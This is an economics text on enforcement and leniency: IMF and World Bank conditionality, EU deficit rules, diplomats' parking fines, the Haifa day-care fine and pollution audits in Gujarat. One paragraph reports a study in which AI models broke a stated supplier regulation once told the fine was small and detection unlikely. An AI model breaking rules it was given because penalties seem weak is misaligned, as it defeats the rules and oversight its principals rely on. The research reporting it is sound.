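Unlike the World Bank in the 1980s, the IMF often stopped paying. Between 1973 and 1997 its Executive Board, which represents the member governments, approved 615 loan arrangements, twelve of them for Kenya. Mussa and Savastano found in *The IMF Approach to Economic Stabilization* that borrowers received the full amount in only 34.8 percent of these arrangements and less than half in 36.9 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the Fund's strictness, because a few of the borrowers that received less than half had recovered so fast that they no longer needed the money, and some of the later arrangements were still running when the count ended. But payments usually stopped early because a government had departed from the agreed policies and could not agree with the IMF on new ones.

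An IMF borrower must meet numerical targets, usually every quarter, for measures such as the public deficit and the central bank's lending. If it misses one, the Fund may grant a waiver. Otherwise payments stop while the two sides negotiate, and resume if the Board approves a revised programme. The Fund can therefore show leniency by ending a suspension quickly as well as by granting a waiver. A government that loses access for two months suffers much less than one that loses it for two years, though both are recorded as punished.

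### How long African borrowers were punished

Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, measured that second kind of leniency. He used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to work out when each had access to IMF money. Suspension was usually automatic once a government missed its targets, but the Board had more choice about when to resume lending and on what terms. So Stone looked for political influence in how long a country stayed cut off, which he calls the "punishment interval".

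He estimated how various ties to the United States, France and Britain affected that length, holding constant the borrower's economic policies and domestic politics. One tie was membership of the CFA franc zone, a currency union of mostly former French colonies whose currency France guarantees. Another was membership of the Commonwealth, the association of mostly former British colonies.

| Tie to a patron | Estimated reduction in punishment | 95% confidence | Did these countries break their terms sooner? |
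|---|---|---|---|
| Highest US aid instead of lowest | About 18 months | At least 4.7 months | Yes, by at least 9 months |
| CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months | At least 6 months | No clear effect |
| Commonwealth | 12 months | 2 weeks to 2 years | No clear effect |
| UN votes most like France's instead of least | – | More than 7 months | No clear effect |

The figure for US aid depends heavily on Egypt. The average African country received about US$32 million a year from the United States, while Egypt received roughly US$2 billion in the early 1990s. A more typical difference in aid of one standard deviation shortened the punishment by anywhere from less than one month to 3.5 months.

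Size does not explain the pattern, since countries with larger financial stakes in the IMF did not get relief any sooner. Aid from France or Britain made no difference either. Economic performance explained surprisingly little. A sharp fall in a central bank's reserves made suspension more likely, as it was supposed to under the rules, but had no clear effect on how long the suspension lasted.

France's and Britain's friends may have earned a quicker return to their IMF programmes by having better policies. Stone replies that, if so, they should also have kept to their programmes for longer, and they did not. This is a reasonable answer, although it doesn't rule out that they worked harder to repair their policies once the money had stopped. Stone had no record of patrons intervening at the Fund and inferred that they did from which countries benefited.

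Members of favoured groups were treated leniently on average, but not in every case. Kenya belongs to the Commonwealth, yet it went more than two years without a new agreement after the IMF suspended its programme in 1997.

Patrons had a motive to intervene. Stone estimates that African cabinet governments in good standing with the IMF lasted over a year longer than those that were not, and at least four months longer with 95 percent confidence. But he found no sign that suspending a programme made coup attempts more likely. This weakens the most defensible argument for leniency, that strict enforcement might lead to violence in a poor country.

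Stone tested whether the IMF is lenient because of its staff or because of its powerful members. The economist Roland Vaubel had proposed the first explanation in 1986, arguing that IMF staff like to lend because lending justifies their budget, much as pressure to spend led aid agencies to pay Kenya. If that were the cause, the Fund should be strictest with the countries that powerful members care about most, because those members will be watching. Stone found that it was most lenient with those countries. He concluded that the powerful members were the problem, and that the IMF needs more independence from them rather than more supervision by them.

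### World Bank payments and votes at the United Nations

Kilby (2009), in *The political economy of conditionality*, looked for the same favouritism in World Bank adjustment lending, using data on 97 countries from 1984 to 2005. Figures on the payments and conditions of individual loans were mostly unavailable outside the Bank, so Kilby used substitutes. He used the Bank's total yearly payments to each country with an active adjustment loan, and treated high inflation and failure to devalue the currency as signs that a government was missing its conditions. He counted a government as an ally of the United States if, in the previous year, it had voted with the United States more often on the UN votes that the State Department called important than on UN votes in general.

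For governments that were not friends, inflation 20 percentage points higher was associated with about US$16 million less from the Bank that year, compared with a typical annual payment of US$119 million. For friends, higher inflation made no detectable difference. Similarly, governments that were not friends received more money when they devalued, but devaluation had no clear effect on payments to friends. The results held for Africa alone and for each half of the period. They disappeared in countries and years without an adjustment loan, as they should if the loans' conditions were responsible.

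Kilby calls this evidence indirect. Inflation can rise for reasons other than a broken promise, and the Bank may have set easier conditions for friends from the start, though he doubts this explains the whole difference. Friends also made up 87 percent of the observations, so the evidence that the Bank was ever strict comes from only about 140 of some 1,090 country-years.

When Kilby analysed all governments together, inflation had no statistically significant effect on payments. A researcher with only those combined figures would have concluded that the Bank did not enforce its conditions. Svensson found that reform and payment were unrelated across 200 programmes, which may partly be because his data also combined a large group of governments that the Bank excused with a small group that it did not.

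Favouritism also limits what Svensson's contest between borrowers could achieve. In the worked example of the contest, the lender refused to pay a government that had broken its promise, because it gained 17 by refusing and lost 14. Suppose the government is an ally of the lender's largest shareholder, and the lender loses another 5 by annoying that shareholder. It now loses 19 by refusing, which is more than the 17 it gains, so it pays. Kilby likewise argues that reforms that change the incentives of an agency's staff may disappoint if the pressure to pay comes from a government above them.

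### After the Cold War

While Stone and Kilby compare countries, Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, compares two periods. He argues that during the Cold War African governments had little reason to believe Western donors' threats to cut aid if they did not become more democratic, because the donors put their geopolitical aims first. The threats became more credible when the Soviet Union collapsed. An earlier study had found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. Dunning reanalysed it and showed that the effect was confined to the years after the Cold War.

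The compliance condition predicts this result. Donors could always have withdrawn aid, so F already existed, but e rose once they had less need of allies. However, the end of the Cold War also discredited one-party rule and encouraged opposition movements, so democracy might have spread in these years even without donors' threats. Kenya legalised opposition parties in December 1991 under pressure from both donors and protesters, and comparing periods cannot separate their effects.

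Some governments kept their protection after the Cold War. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, found that aid was associated on average with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War. But undemocratic governments of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change afterwards.

### Allies that lost aid anyway

Donors sometimes suspend or delay aid even to strategically important countries. Britain had important strategic interests in both Pakistan and Afghanistan, but it suspended £20 million of aid to Pakistan in November 2007, after Pakistan's government declared a state of emergency, and delayed £85 million for Afghanistan in 2010 over doubts about financial management. Haley Swedlund, a political scientist, uses these cases in *Can foreign aid donors credibly threaten to suspend aid?* to argue that an aid agency's own interests sometimes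 outweigh its government's foreign policy.

Her best example is Uganda, a Western ally against terrorism in East Africa. In 2012 the Ugandan government discovered that US$11 million of donors' money had disappeared from an account in the prime minister's office. It reported the theft to the donors, who suspended over US$300 million in aid. A year later, Uganda violated its own citizens' rights by passing a law that punished some homosexual acts, and donors suspended a little over US$100 million, about a third as much.

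Swedlund surveyed 114 heads of aid missions in 20 African countries. Fifty-three percent said that corruption in one of their agency's own projects would very likely lead it to suspend aid, but only 17 percent said the same of a decline in respect for civil liberties. Because officials might be reluctant to admit tolerating abuses, she also ran a list experiment. Some respondents saw four statements, others saw the same four plus a sensitive one, and each reported only how many were true. The difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agreed with the sensitive statement. An estimated 45 percent believed that their agency would keep paying a cooperative government despite political repression that included suspected assassinations of opposition leaders. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 18 to 73 percent.

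The answers depended on how many people could block a suspension. At multilateral agencies such as the World Bank, where many governments have a say, an estimated 71 percent of respondents expected their agency to keep paying. The estimate was 8 percent at national agencies under a development minister, who can decide alone.

These are officials' predictions about hypothetical events, and Swedlund did not compare important recipients with unimportant ones, so her evidence qualifies Stone's and Kilby's findings without contradicting them. A patron's protection is strongest when inaction would embarrass nobody at the agency. Ignoring stolen aid is more embarrassing than ignoring a missed inflation target, because only the theft makes headlines at home.

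### What other borrowers learn

There is fairly strong evidence that countries favoured by powerful states were treated more leniently, but the claim that this made other countries comply less is an inference. Kilby writes that lax enforcement leads borrowers to expect that the Bank will not enforce other conditions either, and so "broadly undermines compliance", but he did not test this. In Stone's model, by contrast, the IMF is stricter with unimportant countries because it has less to lose by punishing them. Those countries know this, so they are better deterred than the favoured ones. His data support half of this prediction, since countries with more US aid broke their terms sooner. We cannot tell from the data whether the others would have complied better if the Fund had treated everyone alike.

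The disagreement depends on whether an ordinary borrower believes it might be a favourite. Suppose that breaking the terms is worth 30 more to a government than its other reasons to obey (g − n = 30), and that it would expect to lose 50 if the lender acted on every known violation (p × F = 50). The lender acts on 80 percent of known violations by ordinary borrowers and on none by its favourites. A government that knows it is ordinary expects to lose 0.8 × 50 = 40, so it complies. If half of all borrowers are favourites and the government cannot tell whether it is one, it puts the chance that the lender acts on a known violation (e) at 0.4. It then expects to lose only 20, so it breaks the terms.

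On this reasoning, favouritism does less harm when everyone can see who the favourites are. A government knows whether France guarantees its currency, but it may not know how much the United States values its votes at the United Nations. But even obvious favouritism can lower n if a government obeyed partly because others had to. To test this, researchers would need to observe the same ordinary borrower before and after it learned that another had been exempted, which none of these studies does.

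### France and Germany in 2003

The euro area is a better place to look for such effects because it has few members, they all accepted the same deficit limit, and their finance ministers meet regularly to judge one another's budgets.

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 limited government deficits to 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors deficits and can propose an excessive deficit procedure when a country exceeds the limit, unless the excess is small, temporary and due to exceptional circumstances. National ministers, meeting as the Council, then decide whether to open the procedure. If they do, they set a deadline for correction and can eventually fine euro members. Germany pressed hard for these sanctions in the 1990s because it feared other countries would borrow too much.

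Portugal was the first country to face the procedure, in 2002. It brought its deficit back under 3 percent within the year, partly through one-off measures. Germany and France entered the procedure in 2003. That November, the Commission judged that neither was doing enough to cut its deficit. It was willing to give both until 2005, but it wanted the Council to issue a formal notice, the last step before sanctions.

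The ministers refused. They accepted promises from the French and German governments and suspended the procedures. A country could not vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland opposed the decision.

The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2004 that the ministers had acted unlawfully by replacing the treaty's procedure with their own arrangement. But the Court also held that their failure to adopt the Commission's proposals was not a decision it could annul. In effect, the Council could still avoid enforcement by doing nothing. In 2005 the member states rewrote the rules to allow more excuses and longer deadlines.

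### Spain and Portugal in 2016

After the euro crisis began, the EU tried to make fines harder to avoid. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted against it, so friendly governments could no longer protect a country just by withholding their support.

Spain and Portugal tested the new system. In 2015 Spain's deficit was about 5 percent of GDP and Portugal's was over 4 percent. The Council agreed in July 2016 that neither had taken effective action, and the Commission then had to propose a penalty. The maximum fine was 0.2 percent of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. But the Commission could reduce the fine if a country gave good reasons, and it proposed zero for both, citing the difficult economic situation and the reforms they had made. The Council approved the proposal in August.

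The reform had made ministers more likely to approve a fine, but e stayed near zero because the Commission could choose the amount. Favouritism towards large states alone doesn't explain this, since Portugal is one of the euro area's smaller economies.

Leniency towards large states may still have made the Commission more lenient towards small ones. By 2016 France had received three extensions of its deadline. In May of that year, Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, explained France's leeway by saying "because it is France". Two months later, a fine for Portugal would have been hard to defend. An exemption can set a precedent for the next offender even if it has not changed how other states run their budgets. The Commission did not give this as its reason, so the link is plausible but unproven.

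### The deficit limit in 2026

The EU changed the rules again in 2024. Fines are now up to 0.05 percent of GDP for each six months of inaction, and they accumulate. A smaller fine may be worth having if it makes enforcement more likely. Ministers might be willing to impose a modest fine on a neighbour, though they have not yet shown that they will.

At the start of 2026, nine of the 27 EU member states were in the excessive deficit procedure, including France and Italy. France's deficit was 5.8 percent of GDP in 2024, and it has until 2029 to get below 3 percent. No country had ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit. Sixteen countries, including Germany, had permission to exceed their spending limits to pay for defence. That exemption is less selective than the bargain of 2003, because any member can ask for it and the ceiling is the same for all, at 1.5 percent of GDP a year.

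### Did other governments follow France and Germany?

The timing of deficits gives only weak support to the frequent criticism that the 2003 decision destroyed the rule's authority and encouraged the borrowing that led to the euro crisis. Greece is the most notorious offender, but its revised accounts show deficits above 3 percent in every year from 1997, well before the Council excused anyone. Portugal fits the criticism better, because it cut its deficit under pressure in 2002 and then let it rise to about 6 percent by 2005. However, that rise may also reflect its weak economy and the end of one-off measures that were bound to run out.

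The euro area as a whole moved in the other direction. By 2007 its combined deficit was below 1 percent of GDP, and Germany had balanced its budget. An economic boom was raising government revenue at the time, so this does not prove that the rule was working. But it is evidence against the idea that governments abandoned restraint as soon as they saw two large states escape penalties.

Better evidence comes from *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), by the IMF economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender. They estimated how deficits in EU countries would have been distributed without the Maastricht limit and compared this with the actual figures. They found that the limit led to more deficits near 3 percent and fewer large deficits. It also led to fewer large surpluses, which suggests that some governments treated the ceiling as a target.

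If e was almost zero, the threat of a fine can hardly explain this pull. Some of it probably came from a credible sanction, since countries that failed the deficit test could not adopt the euro. In existing member states, finance ministers could cite the limit against colleagues who wanted to spend more, and bond investors and newspapers could use it as a simple standard for judging governments. These pressures belong in n. Some of the bunching may also come from accounting, because a government slightly over the limit can sell an asset or postpone a bill to get under it.

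An average effect over many years cannot show whether the limit's effect weakened after 2003. But it does rule out the strongest version of the critics' claim, that a limit nobody enforces against France has no effect on any country.

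## Parking fines for diplomats and late fees at day-care centres

New York City's experience with diplomats' parking fines shows how behaviour changes when a lenient enforcer starts to act. The euro area cannot yet provide such evidence because it has never fined anyone. Diplomats at the United Nations (UN) have immunity from prosecution and lawsuits in the United States. The city could ticket their illegally parked cars, but it could not make them pay until late 2002.

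Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, analysed New York City's parking records for diplomats from 149 countries. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, the diplomats left unpaid more than 150,000 tickets worth over US$18 million. About 43 percent were for stopping in loading zones, which usually meant blocking a driveway or the entrance to a business, and 7 percent were for parking in front of fire hydrants.

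In the compliance condition, e was zero, so only a diplomat's other reasons to obey (n) could outweigh the convenience of parking illegally (g). That convenience was probably similar for most diplomats, since 87 percent of the missions were within a mile of the UN complex. Large differences in illegal parking between countries therefore suggest large differences in n.

| Country | Corruption score, 1998 (higher is worse) | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, 1997–2002 | The same, 2002–05 |
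|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 0.50 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| France | −1.75 | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Germany | −2.21 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from countries with more corruption at home tended to leave more tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel estimate that going from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's reduces unpaid tickets by about 80 percent. The link held when they allowed for national income, and when they counted only tickets issued late at night and some distance from the UN, which were unlikely to involve official business. But the raw correlation is weak, at only 0.18. Kuwait had by far the worst record despite a fairly good corruption score, and Colombia's 16 diplomats had no unpaid tickets. A clean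 record could also mean that diplomats parked illegally and paid their fines, as Turkey's often did.

Fisman and Miguel found little sign that Norwegians behaved well because they feared trouble at home. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, most of them about the general problem. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting also did not leave sooner. Fisman and Miguel accept that these checks are not conclusive. Still, the parking data are better evidence of obedience without fear than Tyler's surveys, because parking illegally in Manhattan is really tempting.

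Diplomats also collected more unpaid tickets the longer they had been in New York. The increase happened almost entirely before enforcement began, and it was proportionally largest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level. This fits Ostrom's account of how unpunished violations wear down trust. The difference between countries is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record.

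### Taking away the plates

In October 2002 the State Department gave New York City permission to remove the official plates from diplomatic cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The authorities made examples of 30 countries. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98 percent, from roughly 29,000 a year to fewer than 600.

A little of this drop had other causes. Tickets had already declined after the attacks of September 2001, though much less steeply than in late 2002. Some diplomats may also have started paying their fines instead of parking legally, but the estimated fall is still more than 90 percent when paid tickets are included.

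Two parts of the compliance condition changed at once. The chance that the city would act on a known violation rose from near zero to near certainty, and a diplomat who had once ignored a US$55 fine now stood to lose the plates. The study therefore does not show whether collecting the US$55 would have been enough.

A second new sanction, created by an amendment named after New York's two senators, let the city ask the State Department to deduct 110 percent of a country's unpaid fines from its US aid, but it was never used. Cutting aid over parking would have caused a quarrel between governments, while removing plates was easy and affected only the people who had broken the rule. The city also had no budget it needed to spend on diplomats, so it did not share the aid lenders' reasons for leniency.

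After enforcement began in 2002, diplomats from more corrupt countries still had more unpaid tickets, and the proportional gap was about the same as before. But there were now so few unpaid tickets that the gap hardly mattered. Fisman and Miguel conclude that both norms and enforcement affect behaviour, and that enforcement had the larger effect here. Their results contradict the strong claim that no rule constrains anyone without enforcement, since diplomats from dozens of countries had few or no unpaid tickets while they were immune. The results strongly support the weaker claim that rules lose force without enforcement, because the rule had almost no effect on many of the other diplomats until the city could act.

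### A ten-shekel fine in Haifa

Introducing enforcement can also make behaviour worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent was late. The contract specified the closing time but no consequence for parents who missed it.

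For four weeks, research assistants recorded late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child, about US$2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The manager added it to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. By comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. The centres withdrew the fine without explanation at the start of the seventeenth week, and the assistants kept recording for another four weeks.

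| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–8, fine | Weeks 9–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended, but most parents were still punctual. Each centre had about 34 children, so even 18.5 late pick-ups a week were only about 11 percent of all pick-ups.

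### How a fine can increase lateness

Becker's theory predicts the opposite result. Teachers wrote down the names of late parents, so detection was practically certain, and the centres charged the fine. With p and e both close to 1, the fine should have added about 10 shekels to the cost of being late.

The best-known explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw the extra child care. Before the fine, they may have thought that a teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour they should not abuse. Afterwards, they could see the extra care as a service with a price, and buy as much as they liked without guilt.

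Suppose that coming late is worth 15 shekels to a parent (g), and that guilt about keeping the teacher waiting outweighs up to 20 shekels of convenience (n). Without a fine, the parent comes on time because 15 is less than 20. A 10-shekel fine would strengthen the reason to be punctual if the guilt stayed the same, since the two together would outweigh 30 shekels of convenience. But if paying removes the guilt, n falls to zero and the parent comes late, because 15 is more than 10. If the fine is then withdrawn, lateness is free, and the parent keeps coming late unless the guilt returns.

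Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation based on the punishment parents expected rather than on guilt. Because the contract did not mention lateness, parents may have feared something worse than a fine, such as the centre expelling their child. A parent who saw a 1 in 50 chance of losing a place worth 1,000 shekels would have faced an expected sanction of 20 shekels. When the manager introduced a fine of 10 shekels, parents could infer that she was lenient and would do nothing worse. The expected sanction would then fall from 20 shekels to 10, while n stayed the same.

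The data fit this second account rather well. Late pick-ups in the six centres averaged only 6.5 in the first week of the fine, slightly fewer than before, and then climbed for several weeks, as if parents were testing how much they could get away with. This account also explains why lateness persisted after the manager dropped the fine, since parents had already learned that she was lenient. Gneezy and Rustichini had to assume a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain the persistence in terms of guilt.

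On the other hand, they had evidence that mentioning money can change how people see a task. They paid people to sit an IQ test, and those promised an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. They concluded that they could not rule out either explanation. If parents had been punctual because they feared expulsion, then in Haifa a vague threat deterred lateness more than a precise but small one.

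### Criticisms and later evidence

The study covered only ten centres, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. Lateness rose more in each of the six centres with the fine than in any of the other four. If the fine had made no difference, random assignment would produce this pattern only once in 210 draws. A re-analysis in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) estimates that the fine led to 13 more late parents per centre per week.

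The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, however, suspected that the records were bad, a problem that statistics cannot fix. Econlib, an economics website, quoted his criticisms in October 2005. He complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' counts and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. He also blamed behavioural economists for publicising a striking result without examining it.

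In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and made sure Rubinstein could telephone the managers. Lateness rose again in the six centres that introduced the fine, and rose further after they withdrew it. This time the researchers also tracked individual families, and found that lateness increased most among those who were already late most often. The repetition makes the finding more believable, but the same researchers ran both experiments in the same country.

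Other evidence is mixed. People who only read about a day-care fine say it would make them more punctual, and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. These answers are limited evidence, because people may not foresee how a fine will change their attitude. In *Fee vs Fine*, an experiment in which participants could take money, a penalty charged afterwards had no significant effect on the total taken. Some people took more and others stopped taking it. A charge of the same size paid in advance reduced the total, so putting a price on bad behaviour does not always encourage it.

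A fine that works poorly is also easier to explain than one that backfires. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) presents a model in which financial incentives can weaken moral motives, but the model cannot reproduce the Haifa result. In the model, a fine reduces people's moral reluctance to buy, but this offsets only part of the increase in price, so they still buy less.

Larger fines seem to work as Becker expected. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments*, found that drivers, including those in Israel, ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up. In 1998 the Israeli fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the day-care fine. Drivers were also long used to being fined for this, so a higher fine gave them no new reason to see the offence as something they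 could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a large enough fine would have stopped parents from coming late.

### From individuals to firms and governments

Neither study covered decisions that a firm or government made as an organisation. The diplomats were public officials, but they were acting for their own convenience, and the sanction aimed at their governments was never tried. The New York case does show that an enforcer can still succeed after a long record of inaction if the new sanction is large compared with what offenders gain. The gain from free parking is small, though, and Kenya's president had much more at stake when he reimposed the grain controls despite the donors' freeze.

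Companies sometimes treat fines as a price, but their motives need not have changed. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives* (2026) compared penalties with revenue at fifteen drug companies. The largest penalties went to big diversified firms and cost them only a few percent of one year's revenue. If breaking a rule earns more than the penalty, a firm that cares only about profit will break it and pay. Such a firm felt no guilt about violations to begin with, so even a small fine makes them slightly less attractive. The Haifa effect is a danger mainly with firms whose managers obey because they think they should. A small fine in an AI law could conceivably have this effect on a conscientious developer.

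Fines on companies can also strengthen other motives to comply, because they are often public. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) points out that a firm selling to consumers may fear bad publicity more than the fine, while other firms have less to fear from such publicity. The parents in Haifa, by contrast, paid their fines privately with the monthly bill.

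Companies have begun to delegate some decisions to AI systems, which can show a pattern much like the one in Haifa. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve AI models recommended office supplies for a simulated company. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged US$5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged US$2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time.

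The researchers then added that a breach carried a fine of US$2,400 but that the company was unlikely to be caught. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent. It returned to 100 percent when the fine was US$7,200 and an audit was likely. Five of the twelve models kept complying every time despite the small fine. Most of the twelve were open models that companies can adapt, and the strongest current systems may behave differently. For models that respond as Gemini did, Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to state the rule in the instructions but leave out the size of the fine.

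## Pollution inspections and audits in Gujarat

One remedy for favouritism is to take the choice of targets away from the enforcer. Economists tried this with pollution inspectors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, but inspectors who chose which factories to visit seem to have prevented more pollution per visit than those assigned to factories at random.

In the mid-2000s Gujarat had about 5 percent of India's people and 19 percent of its factory output. It also had three of the country's five most polluted rivers. The state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversaw roughly 20,000 plants. It could order a plant to close, have its water and electricity cut off, or make it install cleaning equipment.

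### Sending inspectors at random

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues began with the Board in August 2009 on 960 heavily polluting plants. In the previous year, inspectors had visited the average plant only 1.2 times, and about 40 percent of plants had received fewer visits than the rules prescribed. The experiment gave a random half of the plants enough extra visits to reach the prescribed minimum, and inspectors could not choose where those visits went. According to J-PAL's summary of the paper, each of these plants was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter.

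The chosen plants received more than twice as many inspections as the others. They were also more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking a pollution limit, according to a 2014 working-paper version. But the Board did not find more plants among them polluting at five or more times the limit, and it did not impose more of its costly penalties. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in the experimental group, so they were not deliberately lenient towards it.

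The extra inspections had almost no effect on average pollution. When the researchers took their own measurements at the end of the study, about 61 percent of readings at comparison plants were within the legal limit. The share was an estimated 3.7 percentage points higher at plants with extra inspections, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The Board also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their obligations, which made no measurable difference.

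### Why inspectors did better when they chose

When inspectors could choose which plants to visit, they concentrated on a few. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of all plants could expect less than one visit a year, while those that looked dirtiest might get ten. In their simulations, the visits inspectors chose led plants to remove three times as much pollution as the same number of random visits.

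This happened partly because the Board reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violations. When it acted against plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for plants more than ten times over. Random visits usually reached plants that were unlikely to face these penalties. Very dirty plants also have more pollution to remove if they clean up.

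The Board's files show that it could make a plant change its operations when it persisted. Inspectors visited one plant in September 2008, and the Board ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment sixteen days later. Inspectors came back twice within a week, were apparently not satisfied, and in May the Board ordered the plant to close again. The plant then changed its production process, and the Board lifted the order in June.

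A hypothetical example shows why the choice of targets matters. Suppose inspectors can make 50 visits a year to 100 plants, cleaning up would cost each plant US$2,000 (g), and the plants have no other reason to obey (n = 0). Allowing for the chance that the regulator does nothing after a visit, the expected loss per visit (e × F) is US$3,000 for each of the ten dirtiest plants and US$200 for each of the other ninety, which are slightly over the limit.

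If inspectors visit plants at random, each plant has a one-in-two chance of a visit. The dirtiest plants then expect to lose US$1,500, which is less than the cost of cleaning up, so no plant cleans up. If inspectors instead visit each of the ten dirtiest plants once, those plants each expect to lose US$3,000 and clean up, and the inspectors still have 40 visits left.

This works only if inspectors know which plants are dirtiest, and in Gujarat they knew rather little. Further simulations in the supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* suggest that a regulator that can detect only a small part of the differences in pollution between plants does best to pursue the few that look worst. They also suggest that a regulator with better information should spread its visits more widely, because it can also find moderate polluters that would be cheap to clean up.

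The estimate that chosen visits were three times as effective comes from a model that assumes the Board picked its targets to reduce pollution as much as possible. But an inspector might also skip a plant because its owner paid a bribe or has a friend in the ministry. The experiment is good evidence that random visits did little, but weaker evidence that inspectors always chose for the right reasons.

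### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

The Board's second source of information, private audits, was close to worthless. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, dissatisfied with inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. 3ie, a non-profit that funds policy evaluations, says that Gujarat is the only Indian state with such a scheme and that none of the parties felt it was working.

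Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so auditors who truthfully reported high pollution risked losing clients, while those known for leniency could expect more business. Plants said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about US$480), but collecting and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the samples. The Board distrusted the reports and reviewed them only superficially. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the scheme abolished, complaining that the Board did not follow up on the audits.

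*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed auditors' incentives at a random half of 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

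At the remaining plants, the researchers repeated a sample of readings without telling the auditors beforehand. This let them compare reported emissions with actual emissions under each arrangement.

| Share of readings | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from a fund and rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Dust from boilers, reported at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust from boilers, at 75–100% of the limit when rechecked | 19% | 14% |
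| All pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 93 percent of boilers met the dust limit, but 59 percent actually exceeded it. The auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, presumably because such reports attract little attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, although some readings still clustered just under the limit.

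In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firms reported far more violations at plants they had been assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people. Auditors had always risked losing their licence for a false report, so F was never zero. The reform removed much of what they gained by lying (g) and made them much more likely to be caught (p).

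Plants that received the new kind of audit also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters, and many of them remained over the limit.

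In the year before the audit study began, the Board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the study. A truthful report therefore put a very dirty plant at risk, and a plant slightly over the limit at much less risk. If the Board had rarely acted on what it knew, as the World Bank rarely did in the 1980s, honest reports would have done little.

Honest audits reduced pollution, but extra inspections did not. Inspectors were already visiting the plants they suspected most, so random extra visits did little to raise those plants' risk of being caught. Honest audits could expose very dirty plants that the inspectors had missed. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two experiments covered different, though overlapping, groups of plants.

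The researchers tested the reform as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Random assignment without rechecks would probably have achieved less, because a plant could still have bribed its assigned auditor. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

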